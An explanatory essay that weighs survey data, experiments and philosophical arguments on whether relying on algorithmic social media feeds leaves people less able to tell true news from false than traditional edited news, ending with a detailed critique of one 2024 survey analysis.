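# Does algorithmic social media make it harder to know what is true than traditional news does?

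## What is being compared, and what would count as a disadvantage?

A social media feed is the stream of posts a person scrolls through on a service such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X. Most of these services default to an algorithmic feed, in which software selects and orders posts for each user, usually by how likely that user is to react. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Traditional news means news that editors choose and check, whether it reaches people in print, on radio or television, or on a news organisation's own site or app.

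Many people believe that getting news from algorithmic feeds puts them at an epistemic disadvantage, meaning that it makes them less able to gain true beliefs and avoid false ones. A student columnist in The Oberlin Review gave the usual reasons: nobody fact-checks a random Twitter user the way a newspaper checks its writers, and recommendation algorithms built to win clicks often promote eye-catching but false material. The columnist conceded that newspapers also seek clicks and exaggerate scientific findings. The belief is plausible, but testing it requires specifying what feeds are worse at and what they are being compared with.

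### How a post or a story reaches the reader

When a user opens an app with a ranked feed, software gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows, from groups and often from strangers. For each post, it estimates the chance that the user will like it, comment on it, share it or keep watching. It multiplies each chance by a weight the company set, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals.

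Suppose a company ranks posts by giving a like a weight of 1, a comment 10 and a share 20. A local paper's report on the city budget has a 10% chance of a like from a particular user, a 1% chance of a comment and a 1% chance of a share, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.40. A neighbour's angry post about the same budget has chances of 8%, 5% and 2%, so it scores 0.08 + 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.98 and appears higher. The calculation doesn't include whether either post is true. The company can add a rule that pushes down posts that fact-checkers have rated false, and it can change the weights whenever it likes, so "the algorithm" is not one fixed thing, even on one platform.

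In a newsroom, an editor decides which events a reporter covers, and before a story is published, someone normally asks how the reporter knows what it claims. Editors weigh importance, but also novelty, what rivals are running and what will sell. The story appears under a masthead or logo, which is a source cue, a sign of who produced a story that helps readers judge it. Lee (2025), in *Signal, Noise, and Burnout*, an analysis of how American voters coped with news in 2024, describes checking as largely "prepaid" by the institution, so the reader mostly has to decide whether to trust the brand. The checking left to the reader is the verification burden, the time and effort it takes to find out whether something is true.

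The two systems overlap a good deal. News organisations post their stories in feeds, and journalists report on the videos and rumours that spread there. *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), from the Reuters Institute at Oxford, notes that people on social media are often consuming news from established providers. It also mentions that Watson, a Swiss news portal, has added a TikTok-like "flow mode" to its product. When a broadcaster's report turns up in an Instagram feed, an algorithm has delivered something an editor checked. A survey of where people get news will probably record that as social media.

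### How many people get news from feeds

The best recent American figures come from Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026), based on a survey of 5,166 US adults in August 2026. Fifty-nine percent said they get news from social media at least sometimes, up from 53% a year earlier. The table gives the shares for the groups that differ most.

| Get news there at least sometimes | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65+ | High school or less | College degree |
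| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social media | 59% | 75% | 37% | 59% | 58% |
| News websites or apps | 66% | 59% | 61% | 56% | 76% |
| Television | 63% | 46% | 84% | 69% | 56% |
| Printed papers or magazines | 22% | 14% | 35% | 22% | 23% |

"At least sometimes" includes occasional use, and only 19% of adults prefer social media for news, against 28% who prefer television. The gap was much wider in 2025, at 14% and 34%. Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026) ranks Facebook first among individual sites, with 40% of adults regularly getting news there, followed by YouTube at 34%, Instagram at 23%, TikTok at 20% and X at 10%. TikTok has grown fastest among young adults. *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* (Matsa, 2026) reports that 39% of adults under 30 regularly get news there, up from 9% in 2020.

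The Reuters Institute found that 54% of people across 48 countries and territories use social media and video networks for news each week, more than use television (52%) or news organisations' own sites and apps (51%) for the first time. About 30% called social and video networks their main source of news, and 12% used no other source, double the share in 2020. These figures are less reliable than Pew's, because the Reuters Institute fills quotas from survey panels while Pew recruits its panel at random.

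Most people who get news from feeds also get it elsewhere, so a study that compares "social media users" with "traditional news users" is usually comparing people who rely more on feeds with people who rely more on traditional outlets. Most users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok told the Reuters Institute that they generally see news there only while online for other reasons.

### Four outcomes

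Researchers who ask whether feeds leave people worse off have measured at least four different things.

Felt difficulty is how hard people say they find it to work out what is true. Lee treats it as the reverse of epistemic self-efficacy, which is a person's confidence that they can tell true claims from false ones. Pollsters can measure it cheaply in very large samples. But it measures confidence rather than actual ability, and Lee warns that a personalised feed may produce an "illusion of competence" in people who have seen only a narrow slice of the news.

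Exposure to falsehood means that false material appeared on a person's screen. Researchers can't fact-check every post, so they usually count material from untrustworthy sources, which are outlets, pages or accounts that have repeatedly published falsehoods, as defined by a rule stated in the study. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) applied such a rule to the feeds of all active US adults on the two platforms. The study relied on the verdicts of Meta's outside fact-checkers, according to a University of Technology Sydney commentary, *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). This method misses false posts from sources with no record of publishing falsehoods, and it includes true posts from untrustworthy sources.

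Truth discernment is how much more a person believes true claims than false ones. Researchers measure it by showing people a mix of true and false headlines, asking how accurate each one seems, and subtracting the average rating of the false headlines from the average rating of the true ones. They measure knowledge of current affairs by people's scores on a quiz about recent events.

These can change in different ways in the same person. For example, an invented reader, Ana, cancels her city newspaper and starts getting her news from Instagram. A researcher tests her before the switch and again a year later.

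| | With the newspaper | A year into Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finds it hard to tell what is true | No | Yes |
| Items from untrustworthy sources, per month | 0 | 12 |
| Average belief in true headlines (1 to 4) | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Average belief in false headlines (1 to 4) | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Truth discernment | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Current affairs quiz | 7 out of 10 | 4 out of 10 |

A pollster who asked Ana how she felt would conclude that Instagram had hurt her, and so would anyone who counted the bad posts. A psychologist who tested her on headlines would find that she had improved slightly, because she has grown warier of everything, but her belief in false headlines has fallen a little more than her belief in true ones. She has also lost track of the city council because her feed rarely covers it.

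Discernment and knowledge come closest to what "epistemic disadvantage" means, since both concern what a person ends up believing. Exposure to falsehoods is only a risk, because people may not believe what they see. Finding it hard to tell what is true takes effort and may lead people to give up on news. But it is weak evidence about accuracy, because people both overestimate and underestimate their own ability.

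Pollsters track trust closely, but it is a separate measure, because more trust leaves people better informed only if the sources deserve it. The Reuters Institute found that 37% of people trust most news most of the time and 22% trust news on social media. In the United States, 62% of adults have at least some trust in information from national news organisations, up from 56% a year earlier (Eddy, 2026, *Americans' Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen in the Past Year*).

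### Harms that belong to the feed

Algorithmic feeds have a disadvantage only if they expose people to more falsehoods, or leave them more confused, than traditional news would have. If a politician's false claim airs on the evening news and also circulates on Facebook, someone who switches from one to the other still encounters it, so exposure to that claim is not a disadvantage of the feed.

It is hard to compare how the same person would fare with each source, because people who use different sources also differ in other ways, such as age. In Pew Research Center's *Americans' Views of 2024 Election News*, 46% of adults under 30 named social media as their most common way of getting political news, against 3% of those 65 and older. Suppose that 40% of young adults and 20% of older ones find it hard to tell what is true, whatever channel they use. In a group of social media users that is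 80% young, 36% will then report difficulty, compared with 24% in a group of television viewers that is 20% young. Age produces this entire 12-point gap, which could be mistaken for an effect of the platform.

Differences in education can distort the comparison in the same way. In the 2026 figures above, college graduates and people with a high school education or less use social media for news about equally often, but the graduates are 20 percentage points more likely to use news sites. If news-site readers do better on a quiz, their schooling may be the reason. Interest in politics probably distorts the comparison even more, since interested people both seek out news and remember it.

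Researchers can adjust for traits such as age, education and interest by comparing people who match on them, but only if they have measured those traits. UTS points out that people drawn to fringe content choose whom they associate with online, and that television, talk radio, politicians, family and friends also shape political attitudes. Random assignment avoids the need to measure every such difference, because a coin toss does not depend on anyone's traits or influences.

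### Three comparisons

The most familiar comparison is between social media and traditional news, which bears on the practical question of whether someone would do better to get news elsewhere. The evidence comes mostly from surveys of people who chose their own news sources, so differences in age and interest can distort the comparison. This evidence also concerns platform choice (which channel a person gets news from) and provides little information about consumption pattern (what the person follows, seeks, skips and reads within that channel).

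Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one isolates the effect of the algorithm. Researchers randomly assign some users to a chronological feed and leave the others with the normal one. The users keep their accounts and friends, but see different posts in a different order. If the two groups end up with the same beliefs, ranking had no detectable effect on those beliefs over that period. Social media could still make it harder to know what is true than traditional news does, because a chronological feed can be full of rumours too.

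The remaining comparison is between social media and no social media. In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen people to leave a platform and compare them with people who stay. The result depends on what the people who leave do instead. Some who leave Facebook will watch more television news, some will open another app and others will get less news, so the experiment estimates the effect of losing the platform, not of replacing it with a newspaper. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists both a feed-algorithm experiment (published in 2023) and a deactivation experiment (2024) from the same election, and readers can easily confuse the questions they test.

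### Odds ratios and null results

Many of the survey findings are reported as odds ratios. Suppose a pollster asks 400 people who rely on social media and 400 who rely on traditional news whether they find it hard to tell what is true. In the social media group, 120 say yes and 280 say no, so the odds of a yes are 120/280, or 0.429. In the traditional news group, 100 say yes and 300 say no, so the odds are 100/300, or 0.333. The odds ratio is 0.429 divided by 0.333, or about 1.29. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The shares saying yes are 30% and 25%, so an odds ratio of 1.29 here means that 20% more people in the social media group said yes, not 29% more.

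Another 800 people would give a somewhat different answer. A 95% confidence interval expresses this variation. If the pollster repeated the survey many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Polls often report this as a margin of error. For example, Fingerlakes1.com (2026) reported a Pew poll in which 58% of American adults considered social media important for getting news. The margin was 1.8 points, which gives an interval from 56.2% to 59.8%.

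For the invented survey, the interval around 1.29 runs from 0.94 to 1.76. It includes 1, so the pollster has a null result, meaning that the pollster detected no effect. This does not show that social media makes no difference. If 25% of traditional news users struggle, the interval is compatible with anything from 24% to 37% of social media users struggling. The upper end would be a large effect, and 800 interviews were too few to rule it out.

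Now suppose the pollster interviews 4,000 people in each group and finds that 25.5% of social media users struggle, compared with 25% of traditional news users. The odds ratio is 1.03, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14. This is also a null result, but it is far more informative because, if the rate among traditional news users is 25%, a rate above about 27.5% among social media users no longer fits the data.

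## Why might a feed make the truth harder to find than a newspaper or a broadcast?

The usual argument is about who does the checking. If an editor spends three hours confirming a story that 50,000 people will read, that is about a fifth of a second per reader. If each reader spent two minutes checking it instead, the total would be nearly 1,700 hours, and most would do it badly, since they can't ring the mayor's office and ask. Checking before publication saves readers that work, and once they have judged a news brand, they can rely on that judgement for years.

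Fallis and Mathiesen (2019), in *Fake news is counterfeit news*, count a story as genuine news only if it has passed through trained reporters, fact-checkers and editors. A story that skipped this process is counterfeit if someone presents it as genuine in order to deceive. A masthead, like a banknote, saves people effort only while it is hard to copy. A website calling itself the Denver Guardian once published a false story about the death of an FBI agent suspected of leaking Hillary Clinton's emails. The name suggested an ordinary city newspaper, and in a feed a link to the site could look much like a link to a real newspaper.

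Readers can also use a brand to decide what to distrust. *What's New About Fake News?* (Pepp, Michaelson and Sterken, 2019) begins with two stories from 2016. In March the National Enquirer, an American tabloid, reported that a prostitute employed by the CIA had murdered the Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia. In October a Twitter account claimed that New York police had found emails exposing a paedophile ring run by Democratic politicians, a story that became known as Pizzagate. The Enquirer is a printed paper with editors, so editing alone guarantees very little. But a reader who knows the Enquirer's reputation can discount all its stories at once. The Twitter account supposedly belonged to a Jewish lawyer in New York, but a white supremacist ran it. Someone who came across the post had no such reputation to judge it by.

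Feeds are full of sources whose expertise is hard to judge. Amico-Korby, Harrell and Danks (2024), in *Building Epistemically Healthier Platforms*, searched TikTok for exercises to relieve back pain. They found a self-described doctor promising a fix in seconds, a user whose relative had tried something that worked, and an apparent physical therapist using medical jargon. A viewer without medical training can't tell which of them is qualified, or whether the qualified ones are right. The order of the videos doesn't help much if software has ranked them by how people are likely to react. Lee adds that users have to pick out the news from the holiday photos, and then the true news from the false.

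Lee goes too far, though, in describing this as a constant effort over every item. A BBC report in a feed usually still has the BBC's name on it, so a reader who already trusts the BBC can rely on the report without judging it from scratch.

### Missing stories and repeated ones

A feed could contain nothing false and still leave its reader badly informed. People rely on others to report whatever matters, and they draw conclusions from silence. For example, they assume a bridge is still standing because no one has mentioned a collapse. They are relying on what the philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls coverage-reliability, which is how completely the relevant reports from their whole community reach them. Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, imagines a social network made up only of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. Its members would hear about every development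 in opera and avant-garde art, but might miss their country's slide into fascism.

Nguyen calls such a network an epistemic bubble, because its coverage is inadequate when it leaves out relevant voices. A bubble can form without anyone intending it. People fill their feeds with friends they like or find funny, and friends tend to be similar and to miss the same things. Software then filters the feed further. Newspapers leave things out too, as Nguyen concedes, but personalised filters differ between users and are largely hidden. A subscriber to a conservative daily knows roughly what it will underplay and can buy another paper, while a feed user often doesn't know what the software has dropped and so can't easily compensate.

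Bubbles also make people overconfident, because agreement inside them is weak evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a rumour is as likely to be true as false, and thinks a friend is three times as likely to post it if it is true than if it is false. One post raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. Three friends who found out independently would raise them to 27 to 1, or 96%. But if all three copied the same post, the reader should stay at 75%. Nguyen uses Wittgenstein's example of someone who looks through a stack of identical newspapers and grows more confident with each copy.

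Friends who form their opinions independently can also mislead a reader who picked them because they agreed with him. Nguyen's example is a person who trusts a group of peers because they all believe in the Paleo diet, then takes their agreement about the diet as evidence for it. Agreement that comes from copying can still be useful, however. When scientists in other fields accept what climate specialists tell them, their agreement is some evidence for the claim, because they had good reasons for choosing whom to trust.

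Members of an echo chamber, unlike people in a bubble, have learned to distrust outsiders, so they may hear plenty of opposing views and dismiss them all. Showing people what they have missed can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber, whose members expect outsiders to attack them. People who write about social media often treat the two as the same thing. Nguyen's main example of an echo chamber, drawn from research by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, is the audience of the talk-radio host Rush Limbaugh and of Fox News, both broadcasters. So bubbles give some reason to expect worse from a personalised feed, but echo chambers give much less, since people can end up in one without using social media.

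### How far readers can protect themselves

If readers have to check claims themselves, how well they can do it matters. Millar (2021) argues in *Misinformation and the Limits of Individual Responsibility* that most people could not reasonably be expected to use any method that would largely protect them from false claims on social media. Quitting social media would protect them, but for many people feeds are the cheapest and most convenient source of information and a main way of keeping up with friends and family.

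Two other philosophers, Michel Croce and Tommaso Piazza, had suggested the milder remedy of following newspapers and broadcasts as well as the feed. Readers would then see corrections, and could treat a story's absence from the mainstream press as a sign that it was false. Millar doubts both benefits. A correction usually makes people's beliefs more accurate, but not as accurate as if they had never seen the falsehood, and the improvement soon fades. Not seeing a story in the mainstream press is weak evidence that it is false, because editors may have thought it unimportant or the reader may have missed it the day it ran.

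Falsehoods do damage even when people don't believe them. In an experiment by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues that Millar cites, people who recognised a fake story as inaccurate still rated it as less inaccurate each time they saw it. In another, by Sander van der Linden and colleagues, reading that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming improved people's estimates of the consensus, but reading afterwards that there was no consensus wiped out the gain.

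Thinking harder helps readers spot a falsehood only when it conflicts with something they already know. Few people know much about vaccines or election security, and a personalised feed tends to show its users falsehoods that fit what they already believe.

Millar sets a high bar, since a method counts only if it "largely" protects people. Millar accepts that reading better news and pausing to reflect would both help marginally, but the experiments don't establish how much harm remains for someone who sees only a few falsehoods a month. Much of the argument also applies to traditional news. Reporters who want to seem balanced repeat false claims alongside true ones. Millar cites research by Yochai Benkler and colleagues, which found that Donald Trump's false claims of voter fraud in 2020 reached huge audiences largely through traditional news coverage. Millar explicitly doesn't assume that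 misinformation on social media does more harm than misinformation in traditional media.

Philosophers also disagree about whether users ought to check. Hu (2025), in *Social Media and the Epistemic Environment*, cites Regina Rini and Neil Levy as holding that individuals aren't responsible for the spread of fake news, because believing it can be rational. Most people learn most things by accepting what people they trust pass on. Hu grants that such a belief can be justified but argues that acting on it, including by sharing it, may still be wrong when enough is at stake. Hu compares this to sexual consent, where a person may have good grounds for thinking that someone has consented and still do wrong by acting on that belief.

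Hu concludes that people who want to share important news have a duty to verify it if they can. If they can't, they have a duty to make clear how they mean the share, because it can be an endorsement, a question or a joke. Other considerations can outweigh these duties. People who scroll without sharing benefit only if the duties improve what others post.

### The case for unedited sources

In *The Trouble With ‘Fake News’*, Coady (2019) agrees that more false reports are circulating than ever before, but denies that this has left people worse off. One reason is that traditional news outlets' fact-checking was never as thorough as its admirers suppose. The New York Times told its writers in its integrity guidelines that they were their own principal fact-checkers and often the only ones. In Coady's view, big publishers kept fact-checkers mainly to avoid libel suits and bad publicity, and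 the public never saw their work. Organisations such as PolitiFact and Snopes now publish their checks of politicians' claims, so readers can judge the checking for themselves.

Trust in a respected outlet can also hide its errors. In 2002 and 2003 Judith Miller published many stories in the Times with false claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. Miller later said that her job had been to report what the government thought about Iraq's arsenal, not to assess the intelligence. A few years later the Times, The Washington Post and National Public Radio declined to use the word "torture" for American interrogation practices that they called torture when other governments used them. A reader who had already, and sensibly, decided to trust these outlets had no particular reason to check those stories.

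In *Social Epistemology*, Goldman describes a model by the economist Roger Koppl in which forensic laboratories send reports to jurors, who can't examine the evidence themselves. A laboratory with a monopoly knows that prosecutors like to hear of a match and that no rival will contradict it, so it reports too many matches. Koppl and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in an experiment and found that the error rate was two-thirds lower with three senders than with one. This is a good argument for having several sources, but the benefit depends on their looking into the same question separately, and three accounts copying one post don't do that. A person can also get the benefit by reading three newspapers.

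Some of the best-known arguments for correction by other users date from the time of blogs. The American judge Richard Posner argued in 2005 that bloggers catch mistakes faster than newspapers because thousands of them are specialists, their readers add comments, and corrections spread almost at once, whereas a newspaper might take weeks to publish a retraction. Goldman (2008), in *The Social Epistemology of Blogging*, replied that bloggers were free-riding on conventional journalism by copying and linking to its reporting, so part of the credit for the errors they caught belonged to the newspapers. People also generally chose which blogs to visit, whereas a feed ranks posts by expected reactions and may show a rumour to a million people and the correction to far fewer. Newspapers have a similar problem. Coady notes that The Washington Post gave some of its retractions much less prominence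 than the original stories.

Access to specialists matters most when the official source is wrong or confused. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention discouraged the public from buying masks, then reversed its advice in April 2020. Hu points out that professionals publicly shared what they knew about masks on social media. The same platforms were full of misleading claims about masks, which many people had come to treat as a sign of political loyalty. Hu thinks the outcome depends largely on what people are looking for. Someone choosing a laptop wants accurate reviews and will benefit from thousands of strangers' opinions, but someone who wants to hear that their party is right will find that too. Even someone looking for the truth has to work out which professionals are genuine, as with the back-pain videos.

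Coady also argues that people should want knowledge as well as freedom from error. Someone who never looked at the news would believe no false news, but would also know nothing about current events. If people now hold more false beliefs because they take in more information, they may have gained more than they have lost. This is a fair objection to counting only false beliefs. But Coady's claim that readers are now much better placed to judge what they see is an impression, unsupported by any measurement of what they end up believing.

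### When a check is worth making

Let q be the chance that an item is false, L the loss from believing it if it is, and c the effort of checking it, measured in the same units as L. A reader who believes the item without checking loses q × L on average, so checking is worthwhile when q × L is greater than c.

Suppose that believing a false item is as bad for the reader as wasting an hour, so L is 60 minutes, and that a check takes 2 minutes and is always right. The threshold is then 2/60, or 3.3%. If an item has a 1% chance of being false, the expected loss from believing it unchecked is 0.6 minutes, so checking it would waste time. At 5%, the expected loss is 3 minutes, so checking is worthwhile.

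Suppose the reader sees twenty items a day. If they come from a good newspaper, where 1% of items are false, the reader doesn't need to check any and accepts an expected loss of 12 minutes. If they come from a feed where 5% are false, the reader should check them all, which takes 40 minutes.

However, an average can hide differences between sources. Suppose that fifteen of the items in the feed come from known outlets and each has a 1% chance of being false, while the other five come from strangers and each has a 17% chance. The average is still 5%. A reader who can tell which items are which will check only the strangers' posts, which takes 10 minutes, but one who can't has to treat every item as having a 5% chance of being false.

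| Twenty items a day | Items checked | Minutes spent checking | Expected loss from unchecked items (minutes) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One good newspaper, 1% false | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Mixed feed, 5% false, sources clear | 5 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Mixed feed, 5% false, sources unclear | 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Feed of three known outlets, 1% false | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The two mixed feeds contain the same falsehoods, but finding the truth takes about twice as much effort in one of them because the reader can't see where the items came from. The feed of three known outlets takes the same effort as the newspaper, even though software chose the order of the stories. So it matters whether people notice and use source cues in a feed, which experimenters have tested.

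The philosophers disagree partly about the numbers. If Posner and Coady are right that other users make checking quick, c might fall to half a minute. The threshold would then drop to 0.8%, and it would be worth checking everything. The newspaper reader and the user of the worst feed in the table would each spend 10 minutes, so the feed would no longer be at a disadvantage.

Suppose instead that Millar is right and a check undoes only half the harm of meeting a falsehood. Checking an item with a 5% chance of being false saves an expected 1.5 minutes but takes 2, so a sensible reader stops checking and accepts an expected loss of 60 minutes a day. This reader spends no time checking and might well tell a pollster that keeping up with the news is easy, but is worse off than anyone in the table.

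Readers also have to estimate q, and they can guess too high or too low. Someone who trusted the Times on everything in 2002 might have put the risk at 1% when it was far higher for stories about Iraqi weapons. If it was 20%, the expected loss from each unchecked story would be 12 minutes, as much as from a whole day of reading the good newspaper.

Harris argues in *Misinformation, Content Moderation, and Epistemology* (2024) that misinformation threatens knowledge partly by making people doubt accurate reports. Harris's example is Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer who held out on a Philippine island for nearly thirty years after the Second World War. Onoda had been taught about faked messages, so when search parties left newspapers showing Japan at peace, he took them for fakes. Ordinary readers who have heard a lot about bots and deepfakes may make a smaller version of this mistake.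 If they treat items with a 1% chance of being false as though the chance were 5%, they spend 40 minutes a day avoiding an expected loss of 12 minutes. Harris notes that exaggerated reports about misinformation can also lower trust, so some of the burden might come from feeds' reputation rather than their content.

A post with a 1% chance of being false isn't worth a 2-minute check for one reader, but if someone shares it with 100 followers who will believe it, the expected loss is 60 minutes in total and the check is worth doing. This is the economic case for Hu's duty of verification, and for having editors. But the person who shares the post spends the 2 minutes while other people get nearly all of the benefit, so without some sense of duty many won't bother.

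Applying Coady's point about knowledge also requires putting a value on a true item. If a true item is worth 4 minutes of the reader's time, an item with a 5% chance of being false brings an average gain of 3.8 minutes and takes 2 minutes to check, so it is worth having if the newspaper wouldn't have carried it. If a true item is worth less than about 2.1 minutes, the reader would do better to scroll past.

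The argument about checking before publication applies only to feeds with many unreliable sources, whose users can't easily tell which sources are reliable and have no easy way to check claims themselves. Whether most people's feeds are like that is an empirical question. Lee expected Americans who relied on social media to report more difficulty in working out what was true, but found no significant difference.

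## Do people who rely on social media find it harder to tell what is true?

Lee tested the idea on a survey that Pew Research Center ran from 16 to 22 September 2024, about two months after Joe Biden left the presidential race and a gunman shot at Donald Trump. Pew interviewed 9,680 American adults, and Lee analysed about 9,360 of them, leaving out people who had skipped a key question.

In its *American Trends Panel Wave 155 September 2024 Final Questionnaire* (2024), Pew Research Center asked, "What is the most common way you get political and election news?" People could choose print, radio, television, social media, news websites or apps, search engines, podcasts or some other way. Lee combined print, radio, television and news sites into a "mainstream" group, kept social media separate, and put everyone else in a third group.

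Pew also asked whether people generally found it difficult or easy "to determine what is true and what is not" when they got news about the campaign. The question had no middle option, and 52% chose "difficult".

Lee found no support for three predictions: that social media users would have more difficulty telling what is true, that inaccurate coverage would explain the gap, and that the gap would be widest among people worn out by election news.

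### How large a difference could remain?

In the main model, Lee used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of answering "difficult" change with news channel, age or education while the other two stay fixed. Each coefficient is the natural logarithm of an odds ratio, so a coefficient of 0 means no difference in the odds.

Social media users were very slightly less likely to report difficulty than mainstream news users. The coefficient was -0.03, an odds ratio of 0.97. The standard error was 0.09, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 0.81 to 1.16.

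If 52% of mainstream users find it difficult to tell what is true, this interval is consistent with anything from 47% to 56% of comparable social media users finding it difficult. Taken at face value, the result rules out social media users being worse off by more than about four percentage points. They could still be worse off by less than that, or better off by up to five points.

The table gives the main results, with intervals calculated from Lee's coefficients and standard errors. The fatigue result comes from a second model and applies to mainstream users.

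| Comparison | Odds ratio for "difficult" | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social media, against mainstream news | 0.97 | 0.81 to 1.16 |
| Search, podcasts and other, against mainstream news | 0.91 | 0.80 to 1.05 |
| Ages 30–49, against 18–29 | 0.92 | 0.78 to 1.07 |
| Ages 50–64, against 18–29 | 0.77 | 0.66 to 0.90 |
| Ages 65+, against 18–29 | 0.72 | 0.62 to 0.85 |
| College degree, against no high school diploma | 0.76 | 0.60 to 0.97 |
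| Postgraduate degree, against no high school diploma | 0.54 | 0.42 to 0.69 |
| Likes the coverage, against worn out by it | 0.47 | 0.43 to 0.52 |

In Lee's main model, a mainstream news user under 30 without a high school diploma has about a 60% chance of answering "difficult". For one over 65 with a postgraduate degree, the chance is about 37%. For otherwise similar people who use social media instead, each figure differs by less than one percentage point.

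### Does inaccurate coverage explain anything?

Lee tested the second prediction with mediation analysis, which splits a difference between two groups into a part explained by a third factor and a part that isn't. The third factor was people's answer to "How often have you seen inaccurate news coverage about the 2024 presidential election?" If social media users saw more inaccurate coverage, and seeing it made the truth harder to find, the part explained by that factor should be clearly above zero.

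Lee estimated the effect through this route at 0.5 percentage points, with an interval from -0.1 to 1.2. Even at the top of that range, it would make only about 1.2 in every 100 social media users answer "difficult" when they otherwise wouldn't have. The estimated direct effect was -1.3 points, with an interval from -6.0 to 3.1.

The survey question doesn't fit the theory very well, though, because it is about news coverage of the election in general, and the theory is about what appears in a person's own feed. A TikTok user who keeps seeing invented quotations from strangers might not count them as news coverage, and a Facebook user might answer with cable television in mind.

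Pew also asked how often people saw inaccurate election news from the sources they turned to most. *Accuracy of election news* (Shearer, Lipka and colleagues, 2024) reports that 37% of adults said they saw inaccurate coverage very or extremely often, but only 10% said they saw it that often from their own main sources. Either people choose sources that are better than average or they judge the ones they like more leniently. Either way, the question Lee used mostly measures what people think of the media in general. The question about people's own sources, which was in the same survey, would have been a better test.

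### People who are worn out

Fatigue was most clearly associated with difficulty telling what is true. Pew asked people whether they liked seeing a lot of campaign coverage or were worn out by it, and 59% said they were worn out. Among mainstream users, the odds of answering "difficult" were about 2.1 times as high for people who were worn out as for those who liked the coverage. Since 52% of everyone reported difficulty, that ratio implies roughly 60% of the worn-out group did, compared with 41% of the rest.

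Lee expected fatigue to affect social media users more, but the estimated effect was slightly smaller for them. Fatigue multiplied the odds by about 1.7 among social media users, and the difference from 2.1 could easily be due to chance (interaction coefficient 0.20, standard error 0.19). This test was much less precise than the main comparison, so it can't rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

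Lee concludes that exhaustion makes it harder to judge the news, because tired people have less attention to spare. That may be right, but the survey questioned everyone only once, so it could just as well be that trying to work out what is true tires people out. Lee's literature review cites research by Hasell and Halversen in which people who felt misinformed were more likely to become tired of the news. Distrust of journalists could also lead people to report both exhaustion and difficulty judging the news.

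News fatigue was also common before and after 2024. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 155 September 2024 Final Topline* (2024) reports that 59% of adults felt worn out by the amount of news in mid-2016 and 61% did in October 2020. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half felt this way in December 2025, outside an election season.

Lee suggests that the events of summer 2024 were so confusing that newspaper readers found it as hard to tell what was true as everyone else did. If so, difficulty should have been unusually common that September. But 55% of adults had reported it in October 2020, and 51% did in August 2025, when Pew asked about news in general. The 2020 campaign took place in a pandemic, so that year was not a calm one to compare with, but the 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with Lee's explanation.

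### Where are the social media users?

A more serious problem with the main result is that Lee's figure for people who relied mainly on social media differs from Pew's. Lee reports that they made up 5.7% of the sample, or about 530 people, and lists the small number as a limitation. Pew's published figure for the same question in the same survey is 20%.

Pew weights its survey answers so that groups underrepresented in its panel count for more. If the panel had too few young adults, the unweighted share of social media users would be below 20%. Lee's paper doesn't examine whether this could lower the share to 5.7%, but published figures allow a rough check.

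In Pew Research Center's *Where Americans turn for election news*, 46% of adults under 30 relied mainly on social media, compared with 23% of those aged 30 to 49, 7% of those aged 50 to 64, and 3% of those 65 and over. At these rates, an overall share of 5.7% would require at least 86.5% of the sample to be 50 or over, and even that minimum assumes that nobody was under 30 and that everyone aged 50 or over was at least 65.

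Lee's regression shows that the sample wasn't like that. When a survey compares two groups of a and b people on a yes-or-no question, the standard error of the difference in log odds is at least the square root of 4/a + 4/b. Lee gives a standard error of 0.08 for the comparison between people aged 30 to 49 and those under 30. Even if Lee rounded that down from almost 0.085, the two groups together must have had at least 2,200 people, or 24% of the sample. By Pew's age shares, at least 740 of them would have been social media users, and any users over 50 would add to that number.

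The true number was probably higher. Even if the sample skewed very old, with 10% under 30, 30% aged 30 to 49, 28% aged 50 to 64 and 32% older, about 14%, or 1,350 people, would rely mainly on social media.

The regression seems to have used a social media group of roughly 530, so a misprint in the 5.7% can't explain the gap. Lee reports a standard error of 0.09 for the comparison between the social media and mainstream groups. If the mainstream group had about 7,000 members, a social media group of 530 would give that standard error, while a group of 1,350 would give about 0.06. Missing answers can't explain the gap either, since Lee dropped only about 320 people in all.

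This arithmetic could be off, because Pew's age shares are weighted too and panel members may have used social media less than other people their age. But the difference would have to be large to bring the total down to 530.

The published tables don't show the cause. Anyone with Pew's data file could look for it by counting the unweighted social media answers (answer 4 in Pew's questionnaire) in each age group, checking which answers went into which of Lee's groups, and rerunning the regression.

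Until someone does this, Lee's main null result is provisional. If the group labelled "social media" left out many of the people who gave that answer, those people must be in the comparison groups, and the regression hasn't tested the prediction. A corrected analysis might well find no difference again, but it would be more precise, because a standard error of 0.06 would narrow the uncertainty to about three points either way.

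The age result depends on the same check. Lee calls it a paradox that adults under 30, who grew up online, report more difficulty telling what is true than older adults do. Adults under 30 also rely most on social media, so if Lee's social media group is wrong, some of the apparent effect of age could be an effect of social media feeds.

As an extreme case, suppose that reliance on social media explained the entire gap in reported difficulty between the youngest and oldest adults. The gap is 0.32 in log odds, and the two groups' rates of reliance on social media differ by 43 percentage points. Relying on social media would then have to raise the log odds of reporting difficulty by about 0.32/0.43, or 0.74, which would roughly double the odds.

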